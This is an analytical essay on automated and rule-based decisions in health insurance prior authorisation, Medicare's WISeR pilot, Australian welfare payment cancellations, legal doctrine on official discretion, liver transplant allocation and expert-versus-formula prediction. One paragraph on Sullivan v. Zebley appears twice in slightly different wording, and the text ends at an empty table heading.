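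Persell's exceptions and the alert overrides therefore call for different responses. If a rule fits most patients, a departure usually means the patient is unusual, so checking every one finds little. If a rule misfires most of the time, departures become routine, and the organisation should fix the rule before it investigates the doctors. Part of the fix can be automated. The German software could read the latest potassium result before issuing its warning, since "potassium within the normal range" is a condition it can check. A pharmacist might still worry about a patient whose potassium is normal but has risen for three days in a row. Pharmacists would also still be needed with better alerts, since no alert had prompted 158 of the 244 interventions they made in the study.

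### How criteria stand in for medical necessity

"Medically necessary" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because its content is not fixed until someone considers the patient. Large insurers receive too many requests for physicians to consider each one from scratch, so they write their own criteria, such as requiring six weeks of physiotherapy before a back scan, or license commercial criteria such as InterQual and MCG.

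An insurer can safely use such a list to approve scans, but refusing every request outside the criteria replaces the standard of medical necessity with a fixed rule. If the patient meets the criteria, the scan is very probably necessary, and software can approve it. If she doesn't, the scan may still be necessary for a reason the list leaves out, so a physician has to consider it.

*Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* recounts that the health department's inspector general sampled refusals by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The causes included the plans' use of clinical criteria that weren't Medicare's, needless demands for documents, and mistakes by both reviewers and software. The sample covers a single week in 2019, so it can't establish how common such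 refusals are now.

The recorded reasons for refusing claims can change when a government writes the coverage criteria itself. *Claim Denials for Cancer-Related Next-Generation Sequencing in Medicare* reports that, before Medicare adopted a national coverage rule for genetic sequencing of cancers, lack of medical necessity was the recorded reason for 66.1% of refused hospital claims. Afterwards, the diagnosis was the recorded reason for 77.2%. This shift would be expected if payers had stopped asking whether the test was necessary and started checking the diagnosis against a list. According to the study, however, it is unclear how payers use these categories, and some "diagnosis" refusals may still reflect a judgement of necessity.

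### From request to appeal

The warehouse worker's request for a back scan would take roughly this route at a large US insurer:

1. Software runs the fixed checks and compares her record with the criteria. If everything matches, it approves the scan, sometimes within an hour.
2. If something doesn't match, the software sends the request to a nurse, who approves it or passes it to a physician.
3. The physician decides. Her own doctor can often ask for a telephone conversation first, known as a peer-to-peer review.
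4. If the physician refuses, the insurer sends a letter with its reasons.
5. She or her doctor can appeal to a different physician at the insurer, and after that usually to an independent reviewer.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that in 2025 insurers refused 12% of standard prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that marketplace insurers refused in 2023. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that appeals over a popular class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs had persistently low success rates at independent review from 2020 to 2025. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals concerned uses outside the drugs' approved purposes, where a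 fixed coverage rule leaves a reviewer little to judge.

### Software that only approves

Insurers often answer criticism by pointing to step 3. According to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or refuses care. Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals, told TechTarget that such statements are technically true, but that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway."

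Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for back scans. Its software approves 700 and sends 300 to physicians, who refuse 60. Although physicians make every refusal, the software determines which patients are at risk of one. The 300 it sends to physicians have a one-in-five chance of refusal, while the other 700 have none. If one clinic's doctors write "no improvement with physio" and another's write "still sore after six visits", and the software recognises only the first phrase, patients with equally bad backs will face different odds.

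Sending doubtful cases to a physician, as the insurer in the invented case does, is still a sensible way to divide the work, but its fairness depends on how the software picks those cases. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns about software that learns from insurers' past payments. Such software may treat a thin record as a sign that the care is inappropriate, and patients who had trouble seeing a specialist have thinner records. The physician also receives a request that software has already declined to approve, which may influence how she reads it. Sutter made clear that she wasn't accusing physicians of bias.

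Clinics can't easily find out what triggers a review, because insurers often treat the criteria in their software as proprietary. Sutter's company has had some success with a more open arrangement for radiology, in which a national insurer specifies the fields it needs and the company's software fills them in. She said 92% of these requests succeed, and that the company hasn't yet extended the system beyond radiology.

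### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits concern how much a physician has to do before a refusal counts as the physician's own. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx had first flagged claims in which the diagnosis wasn't on the list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for the test. Patients sued in California, alleging that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that it can't block care because the review happens after treatment.

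The suit against UnitedHealth concerns people who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need such care, to end payment against the advice of patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the program helps staff plan care, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a suit against an unnamed large Medicare Advantage insurer, in which the plaintiffs claim that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Even if that figure is right, it covers only the small group of patients who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than most.

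In early 2025, federal judges dismissed parts of both suits and let the rest go forward. In the UnitedHealth case, the surviving claims were for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The company's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could argue that it had broken a written promise. Neither judge decided whether the allegations were true.

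### Medicare's experiment with AI review

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, rarely required prior authorisation before January 2026. That month, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Under the pilot, private technology companies use AI to help review requests for over a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

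A doctor can ask one of these companies for approval in advance. According to a passage from the Congressional Record on Congress.wiki (2026), Medicare will generally pay the claim if the company "affirms" the request. If the company doesn't, Medicare will deny the claim, and the denial goes through the usual appeals process. A doctor who skips the request can still treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

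CMS has a real spending problem to solve. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and the average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. For review, the agency picked treatments that already had published coverage criteria, and it excluded emergencies. It says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Cohere Health, the company reviewing requests in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care", as quoted in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

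The figures so far are incomplete. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that reviewers in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first, and 84% after a physician had looked at those that didn't pass. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first stage. This is roughly how a cautious system should work if the first stage only sorted requests for a physician's attention. But if the company told doctors at that stage that their requests had been denied, most of those denials were wrong by its own physicians' standards, and patients waited while they were corrected.

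The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced the release of about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and doctors' complaints. EFF found from these records that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved, a refusal rate far above the 12% for Medicare Advantage. The comparison is rough because CMS chose the WISeR treatments for their history of misuse, so one would expect more bad requests among them.

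Nobody outside CMS yet knows how often formal appeals succeed. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked CMS for the numbers of approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals in each state (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). According to TELCOR, a billing software company, the members complained in the letter that CMS had released no comprehensive data.

The pilot has reduced the use of these treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their estimates that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%. Neprash said that they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The estimates would be the same whether the pilot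 had stopped useless injections or patients in pain had given up on the paperwork.

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, may be close to giving up. For years he drove two and a half hours each way, every quarter, for an injection that eased his back pain. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that this year he had to make the trip twice to get one injection, and that his clinic then wanted him back to fill in a form about how he felt, but he hasn't gone. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre running the pilot, said in a statement that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

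CMS has pressed the companies over delays. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that the agency ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that within three months CMS had sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or corrective plans. CMS still intends to add more services. In the summer of 2026, Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot but lost on a party-line vote.

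The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. They receive a share of the savings, up to 20% according to EFF's complaint. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) notes that CMS promised to penalise inappropriate refusals and high appeal rates. But under the reporting guide that EFF obtained, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company due $2 million would lose between $100,000 and $200,000, which is a weak deterrent if stricter reviewing brings in more than that.

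CMS now reduces the number of reviews by exempting doctors with a good record for a year, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* gives the threshold as an average approval rate of 80%. This fixed check replaces a judgement about each patient and spares careful doctors a lot of work. But it relies on the reviewing company's earlier decisions, so a doctor whose good requests the company wrongly refused could miss the threshold and face more review.

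Bair proposes a standard record for every refusal. It would name the coverage criterion and the part of it that the request didn't meet, list any missing documents, and state whether the problem was missing evidence, medical necessity or a treatment that the patient should have tried first. A clinician would have to sign it. Curry's clinic would then know whether to send another form or contest the clinical judgement about his back.

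### What state laws ask of the reviewer

EFF argues that a human reviewer probably isn't enough protection unless they have time to evaluate requests and authority to override the software. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to refuse, delay or change care based solely on an algorithm's output, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. Other state laws and bills specify what the human reviewer must do. The table draws on a second Mondaq survey and shows the situation in April 2026.

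| State | Status | Licensed person? | Look at the record? | Judgement independent of the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Enacted | No, any employee or contractor | Yes | Not stated |
| Alabama | Enacted | Yes, a physician or other health professional | Must consider the patient's circumstances and her own doctor's advice | Must evaluate the software's recommendation |
| Arizona | Enacted | Yes, the medical director | Must review each refusal individually | Yes |
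| Oklahoma | Bill | A "qualified human professional" | Not stated | No |
| Louisiana | Bill | Yes, a physician, who must sign | Yes, all medical records | Not stated |
| Pennsylvania | Bills | Yes, a healthcare provider | Yes, and must document the assessment | Yes |

Indiana's human review requirement is narrower than the others because it covers only "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

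The differences between these laws matter most when a reviewer is in a hurry. Suppose a physician at the insurer signs 50 refusals in a minute because the software has marked each request as outside the criteria. She satisfies a law that requires only a licensed person, but breaks one that requires her to look at the record, because nobody can read 50 patients' notes in a minute. Now suppose she opens each file, glances at the first page and then follows the software. She might satisfy Louisiana's bill, depending on what "review" means there, but Arizona's law forbids her to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

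The requirement that a physician reviewer exercise independent judgement is the most demanding and the hardest to enforce. An insurer's computers can log whether she opened the file and for how long, so a regulator can check both. But deciding whether she exercised independent judgement itself takes judgement. If she agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100, she may be deferring to it, or the software may be right that often. Pennsylvania's bills at least require her to document her assessment, which gives a regulator a written record to review.

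Many patients fall outside these laws. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, overrides much state regulation of health plans, particularly where the employer pays the claims itself. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's proposal to get around this by regulating the software as a product. States would validate a coverage algorithm before its maker could sell it, somewhat as the US government reviews high-risk medical devices, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. The duties would fall on the vendor, so a program would face the same test whichever plan used it. Oliva accepts that courts might still read ERISA broadly enough to block such a law for plans that employers fund themselves. If the warehouse worker's employer runs such a plan, she would have to rely on the federal rules about reasons and appeals.

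## Policy exceptions and official discretion

When a law says an official "may" cancel a payment or award a grant, it gives the official discretion, and software that carries out the law has to allow for that discretion. In Australia, two government agencies failed to allow for it and unlawfully cut off the income of nearly a thousand people.

### One word in an Australian welfare law

Many Australians who receive unemployment payments have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a points system that runs mostly on software. A job seeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason may get a demerit. Someone with five demerits enters the "penalty zone" if officials consider them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs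 two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, has to apply again and gets nothing for four weeks.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia decides on the penalties. Until April 2022, a Services Australia officer considering a third failure had to decide only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, under the law the agency "must" cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The government explained that cancelling a payment might have no practical effect or be the wrong response, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

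The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, describes what happened next in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The table compares the steps for a third failure.

| Step | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | Actual practice from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the person persistently failed to meet the requirements? | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides |
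| 2. Is there a reasonable excuse? | Officer decides | Officer decides | Officer decides and records the answer |
| 3. If not, is cancellation the right response to this person's failure? | Nobody asks | Officer decides | Nobody asks |
| 4. Result if there is no excuse | Agency must cancel | Agency cancels only if the officer chooses to | Software cancels at once |

In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, the residual had grown from one question to two, but the system still acted on the answer to the first alone. Suppose a woman who is sleeping in her car mixes up the days, misses an appointment and comes in the next morning. The officer may reasonably find that mixing up the days is no excuse. The new law then required the officer to consider whether four weeks without money was a sensible response to a homeless woman being one day late, but the software stopped her payment as soon as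 the officer recorded the failure.

The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful because neither the officer nor the program considered the question that Parliament had added. Using a computer was not itself unlawful, since Australian social security law lets programs make decisions and treats them as decisions of the department's head, the Secretary. Australian courts have yet to settle whether a program could ever exercise a discretion lawfully, and the Ombudsman advises agencies not to try this without first getting independent legal advice.

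The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when the Secretary paused them. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a separate power, which the department did not pause until September. Some accounts give a figure ten times too high. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, for instance, reports 9,642 job seekers because it includes the footnote number 2 that follows "964" in the Ombudsman's text.

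### How the mistake survived two years of checks

DEWR had asked for the amendment and believed it changed nothing in practice. It told the Ombudsman that the aim was to make the law reflect what officials already did. Its policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later said that nobody had designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

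Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked DEWR what removing "must" would do and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated by email that the bill was not supposed to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

Once the law was in force, the agencies' quality checks could not easily have exposed the mistake. Before each release, DEWR tested its software against its business rules, the department's own description of what the system should do. Nobody had updated the processes behind those rules, so software that ignored the new discretion would pass. Services Australia had a system to find decisions the law didn't support, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to flag one.

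A better test would start from the statute, marking each place where the word "may" gives an official a choice and then finding the screen or meeting where a person makes that choice. There was no such screen or meeting for third failures. The test needs a lawyer and someone who knows the software to work together for a few days. DEWR's two teams each thought that roughly this had already happened.

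Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September 2023, but thought the draft gave DEWR enough to act on. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

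### Compensation and a partial restart

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the case, counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people, some of whom lost their payments more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of the affected job seekers had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. An officer considering whether cancellation was appropriate would have wanted to know about those circumstances.

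DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, of whom 604 had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. On DEWR's own assessment, the missing step would have changed the result for roughly two-thirds of the people affected. This proportion is only a rough guide, because DEWR was reconstructing decisions from old records up to three years later, but it is still far too high to support the claim that the amendment described existing practice.

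The Ombudsman found this approach unfair. The agencies had made the error, yet a job seeker who disagreed with DEWR had to produce evidence about her life from years earlier. The first letter to her gave no date or reason for the cancellation. If she had borrowed money to get through the four weeks, she had to make a separate claim for the cost. In February 2025, months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning job seekers by letter that their next failure could lead to a cancellation.

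In December 2025 the government promised to add human decision-makers to the process. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), they will consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment because someone failed to meet the requirements. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports $44 million in funding, most of it for these decision-makers.

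Some penalties have since resumed, but not the one at the centre of the case. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Secretary Duggan (2026) announced that two other powers would resume on 26 October 2026 if testing went well. One cancels payments to people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and the other suspends payments to people who turn down suitable work. Cancellations for persistent failures would stay on hold until early 2027. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) confirms that both powers resumed that week.

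Welfare groups objected to the restart. Wardley (2026) reports on a statewide protest campaign in *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed*. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) argues in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the restored power still allows cancellation without human oversight. The groups also pointed out that the government had not yet put in place the Digital Protections Framework, safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament had required in 2022.

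### Policies that leave room for exceptions

A ministry with discretion over thousands of similar applications needs a policy, and applicants benefit if they can predict the answer. English common law allows officials to follow a policy rather than approach every case afresh, but forbids them to *fetter* their discretion by binding themselves so tightly to the policy that they no longer consider whether to depart from it. The leading authority is the House of Lords' 1970 decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*, usually cited by its 1971 law report.

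A 1966 Act said that the Board of Trade "may" pay businesses a grant towards new machinery, normally 20% of the cost. The Board decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million over three years on the returnable metal cylinders in which it sold gas, which cost about £20 each. A 20% grant would have come to over £800,000. The company argued that the Board couldn't refuse the money merely because each cylinder cost less than £25.

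Lord Reid, who gave the main judgment, found nothing in the Act on which qualifying applicants should get a grant. The minister, who had taken over the Board's role, could therefore adopt a limiting rule, as long as he acted in good faith and not so unreasonably that he could hardly have exercised real discretion. Lord Reid drew on a 1919 case under which an authority may tell applicants its policy, hear them, and then refuse unless there is something exceptional about their case, but may not decide in advance to refuse to hear a whole class of applications.

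He added that a large ministry will often develop a policy so precise that people could fairly call it a rule. He did not object to that if the ministry would still listen to "anyone with something new to say", which could be done in writing. The minister's officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen had told them, so the company lost this part of its case.

Under this rule, a grants office could build the £25 limit into its software, but it would also need a way for applicants to object and an official who reads the objections and has the power to pay anyway. British Oxygen had a reasonable objection. If the limit was there to spare officials from processing trivial claims, a single claim for 200,000 cylinders wasn't trivial. An official can respond to that argument, even if she decides that the policy should stand, but a program that only compares £20 with £25 can't.

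By the same reasoning, an agency with the new Australian power could adopt a policy of normally cancelling a payment after a third failure, provided an officer asked whether the job seeker's circumstances called for something else. The agencies' actual practice was closer to Lord Reid's second kind of authority, since an officer who had been persuaded that cancellation was pointless had no opportunity to act on that view.

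An official can appear to follow the rule against fettering, though, by reading each objection, pasting in a paragraph that says she has considered it, and refusing every time. Applicants also have to find out that a policy exists before they can say anything new about it. British Oxygen could pay lawyers to do that, but not every applicant can.

### When a fixed table can replace the official

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed a fixed table to settle part of an individual decision. US disability benefits go to people who can't do their old job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Officials used to rely on expert witnesses to testify in each case about what other jobs existed, and similar claimants got different answers. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with the table,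 known as the grid.

Suppose the 52-year-old warehouse worker's back gets worse and she applies for these benefits. An official first establishes that she isn't working, that her condition is severe, that it doesn't match the government's list of conditions serious enough to qualify by themselves, and that she can't go back to the warehouse. Then the official uses the grid. The worker left school at 16 without a diploma and has done only unskilled work. The official decides from her medical records that she can still do "light" work, which involves lifting up to 20 pounds and often a lot of standing. The first row below gives her result, and the other rows show how it would change.

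| Age | Most demanding work she can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Light | Not disabled |
| 55 | Light | Disabled |
| 52 | Sedentary (mostly sitting) | Disabled |
| 49 | Sedentary | Not disabled |

A program could look up the answer in the grid in a millisecond, and her age comes from a birth certificate. But someone has to judge whether her back allows her to do light work or only sedentary work, and at 52 the whole result depends on that judgement. The last step therefore needs no judgement, but an earlier one still needs a good deal of it.

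Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, was in a similar position. An official found that she could do light work, and the grid led to a refusal. An appeal court sided with her because nobody had named specific jobs that she could do, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Campbell was entitled to an individual assessment of her abilities. However, the number of jobs for people with given abilities depends on the economy, not the claimant, so the agency could settle that question once, by regulation, instead of arguing about it at every hearing.

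The grid also allows exceptions. If the warehouse worker were two months short of 55, the official would have to consider whether to treat her as 55 already. If she had severe depression or could barely grip things, the official would have to assess her individually, because the grid deals mainly with physical strength and might not describe her properly. The Court relied on this flexibility when it upheld the grid.

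In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected the use of a fixed list of conditions as the only test for children's disability benefits. Poor children were entitled to benefits if they had an impairment of "comparable severity" to one that would disable an adult, but the Social Security Administration denied any child whose condition neither matched nor medically equalled one on its list. An adult in the same position could still try to show, at a later step, that she couldn't work.

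In Sullivan v. Zebley (1990), the Supreme Court considered how the Social Security Administration decided children's disability claims. The agency used a list of medical conditions to approve claims quickly, but it also denied children whose conditions didn't match or equal a listed one. It assessed adults in that position individually to see whether they could work. The agency argued that this assessment made no sense for children, who don't have jobs. The Court answered that officials could look at how a child's condition affected ordinary activities for that age, such as walking, dressing or playing. The list left out many rare illnesses and combinations of illnesses, and it set a stricter standard than the statute did.

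Together the two cases give a fairly practical test for replacing an official with a table. The table should answer a question that has the same answer for everybody in a given row. People need a chance to dispute which row they belong in and to show that no row fits them. The wording of the statute must also permit the table. If Congress had written a law that paid benefits only for listed conditions, the list alone would have been enough.

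### A formula with exceptions for liver transplants

The US system for allocating donated livers combines a formula, a set of standard exceptions and a review board. There aren't enough livers, so the system tries to give priority to the patients most likely to die without one. Since 2002 it has ranked adults mainly by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of death within three months from blood tests. The original version was:

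MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The formula treats any value below 1 as 1. A patient with a bilirubin of 12, an INR of 2.2 and a creatinine of 2 scores 9.4 + 8.8 + 6.6 + 6.4, which rounds to 31. Later versions added sodium, and then albumin and the patient's sex.

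The formula has no input for tumours. A man with a 3-centimetre liver tumour whose liver otherwise works fairly well scores 10 if he has a bilirubin of 1.5, an INR of 1.2 and a creatinine of 1. His blood tests are accurate but nearly useless as a measure of his danger, because the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer help him.

Patients like him get a *standard exception*. Under the rules that took effect in 2019, a patient could qualify with one tumour of 2 to 5 centimetres, or two or three tumours of 1 to 3 centimetres, if he met other criteria. After a six-month wait, his score rose to three points below the median score at transplant for recent recipients in the area. If the median was 28, he would get 25, which would rank him below the patient with 31 but well above where his blood tests had put him. Software can apply most of these rules without a reviewer, but a radiologist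 still has to interpret the scan.

When other patients have problems that neither the formula nor the standard exceptions cover, such as repeated bile duct infections, their hospitals can write to a review board of transplant specialists to ask for a higher score. Until May 2019, each of 11 regions had its own board, and several used their own criteria. Similar requests were more likely to be approved in some regions than in others, and reviewers judged patients from hospitals that competed with their own for the same livers. A single National Liver Review Board then replaced the regional boards. It has separate groups of reviewers for adult liver cancer, other adult conditions and children. It assigns requests at random to reviewers from across the country and gives them shared written guidance.

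Approval rates are poor evidence of whether a board, regional or national, decides well. If one region approved 90 requests in 100 and another approved 70, the first may have had lenient reviewers, or its hospitals may have sent in only strong cases. Patients' later outcomes are more informative. Researchers can compare candidates whom the board turned down with candidates who had the same blood-test score but never asked for an exception. If the rejected candidates die more often while waiting, the board is probably missing a danger that the formula also leaves out, but if the two groups do equally well, the refusals look sound.

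The same approach can show that exceptions are too generous. Under the earlier rules, patients with liver-cancer exceptions were more likely to get a transplant, and less likely to die waiting, than patients with similar scores from blood tests, although the exception was meant only to equalize their chances. The transplant network added the six-month wait in 2015 and tied the exception score to the local median in 2019. Because the exception was a written rule with a number in it, the network could measure the error and adjust the score, which would have been much harder if an official had been quietly favoring cancer patients.

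### The case against exceptions

Once officials can make exceptions, people with similar cases start to get different results. The Australian Taxation Office may waive interest on late tax when the delay was beyond the taxpayer's control. Partis (2026), in *Tax Ombudsman hands down GIC remission review findings*, reports that an official review found widespread inconsistency, poor communication and too little transparency in how the office makes these decisions. The review also found that the office was too harsh on people who were trying to do the right thing. Charging everyone interest without exception would be more equal, but it would be even harsher on these people.

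People also have a reason to shape their cases to fit the exception. A transplant doctor who writes to the review board advocates for her own patient, and moving that patient up the list pushes somebody else down. After *Zebley*, the US government began to assess how children functioned in daily life. The number of children on disability benefits then rose steeply, and critics claimed that parents were coaching their children to do badly. Investigators found little proof that this was common, but Congress still tightened the definition of childhood disability and abolished the assessment in 1996.

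Fixed criteria can still be gamed. Before the MELD score was introduced, patients in intensive care got priority for liver transplants, and in 2003 three Chicago hospitals settled US government allegations that they had exaggerated how ill some of their patients were. It is easy to check whether a patient is in intensive care, but a hospital can meet that criterion by moving a patient into the unit. The blood tests used in MELD are harder to manipulate, so the choice of evidence may matter more than whether a rule or a person makes the final decision.

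The objection I find hardest to answer, a sceptic might say, is that exceptions go to people who know how to ask.

The figures from DEWR's compensation scheme support the sceptic. DEWR initially turned down 313 people and invited them to send more information. By December 2025 only 54 of them, about one in six, had done so. Some of the others may have had no case, but the agency had already wronged these people, and many would have had to explain a missed appointment from 2022 in reply to a letter that didn't mention the date. The Antipoverty Centre says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties.

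Agencies can reduce this advantage by not waiting for people to ask. The 2022 amendment did this, at least on paper, by requiring the officer to consider each job seeker's circumstances whether or not she raised them. Standard exceptions also help, because a patient whose tumour meets the published criteria doesn't need a doctor who writes persuasive letters. If a review board keeps granting the same request, it can make that request a standard exception and keep its reviewers for the unusual ones.

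The time needed to consider every case depends on how many there are. The 985 unlawful cancellations were spread over 27 months, or about 36 a month. At half an hour each, one officer could have considered all of them in 18 hours a month. The power to cancel payments when people don't reconnect within four weeks involves far more cases. The Antipoverty Centre puts cancellations under the rules that resumed in October at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. At half an hour each, considering them would take 40,000 hours, a year's work for about 25 full-time officers.

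## When a human reviewer improves on a rule or a model

People don't reliably make better decisions than software, which makes the cost of 25 officers harder to defend. Psychologists have been comparing the two since the 1950s, and most of their results favour the software. In prediction tasks, a simple formula usually does at least as well as an expert.

### Experts and formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with a short book in 1954. He compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In *clinical* prediction, an expert thinks about the information and reaches a conclusion. In *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, a formula combines the information in a fixed way, for example by adding up points. Despite the name, clinical prediction includes predictions made by parole officers and university admissions staff.

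In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies comparing experts with formulas. For a fair comparison, they required that the expert and the formula use the same data and that the formula be tested on new cases, since any formula does well on the cases used to build it. In almost every study, the formula equalled or beat the experts. In one, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others matched the recorded diagnosis 70% of the time. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

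*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared experts' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The researchers converted the results to a common scale and counted one method as substantially better if its lead was at least as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, where the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper.

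Kuncel (2013) notes that people are good at collecting information but worse than an equation at combining it, which seems to be where experts lose their advantage. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did, at least modestly. The formula still depended on the pathologists to examine the biopsies and rate the features.

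### The broken leg

Meehl took seriously the objection that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that any one of them has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl replied by imagining a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reported that the professor had just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

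The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to establish and almost decides the matter by itself. It is also rare, so the formula's designers had too few past cases to include it. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their overrides are wrong than right.

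Suppose the insurer has a model that predicts whether a back scan would change a patient's treatment. The model recommends refusing 1,000 requests and is wrong about 200 of them. In 20 of those 200, the notes contain a decisive fact that the model doesn't use, such as a fever that began after a spinal injection. A physician reads the notes and catches 18 of the 20. She also overrides the model in some other files because of details that seem just as decisive but aren't. In those files the model is wrong at its usual rate, one time in five.

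| Other files in which she overrides | Total overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
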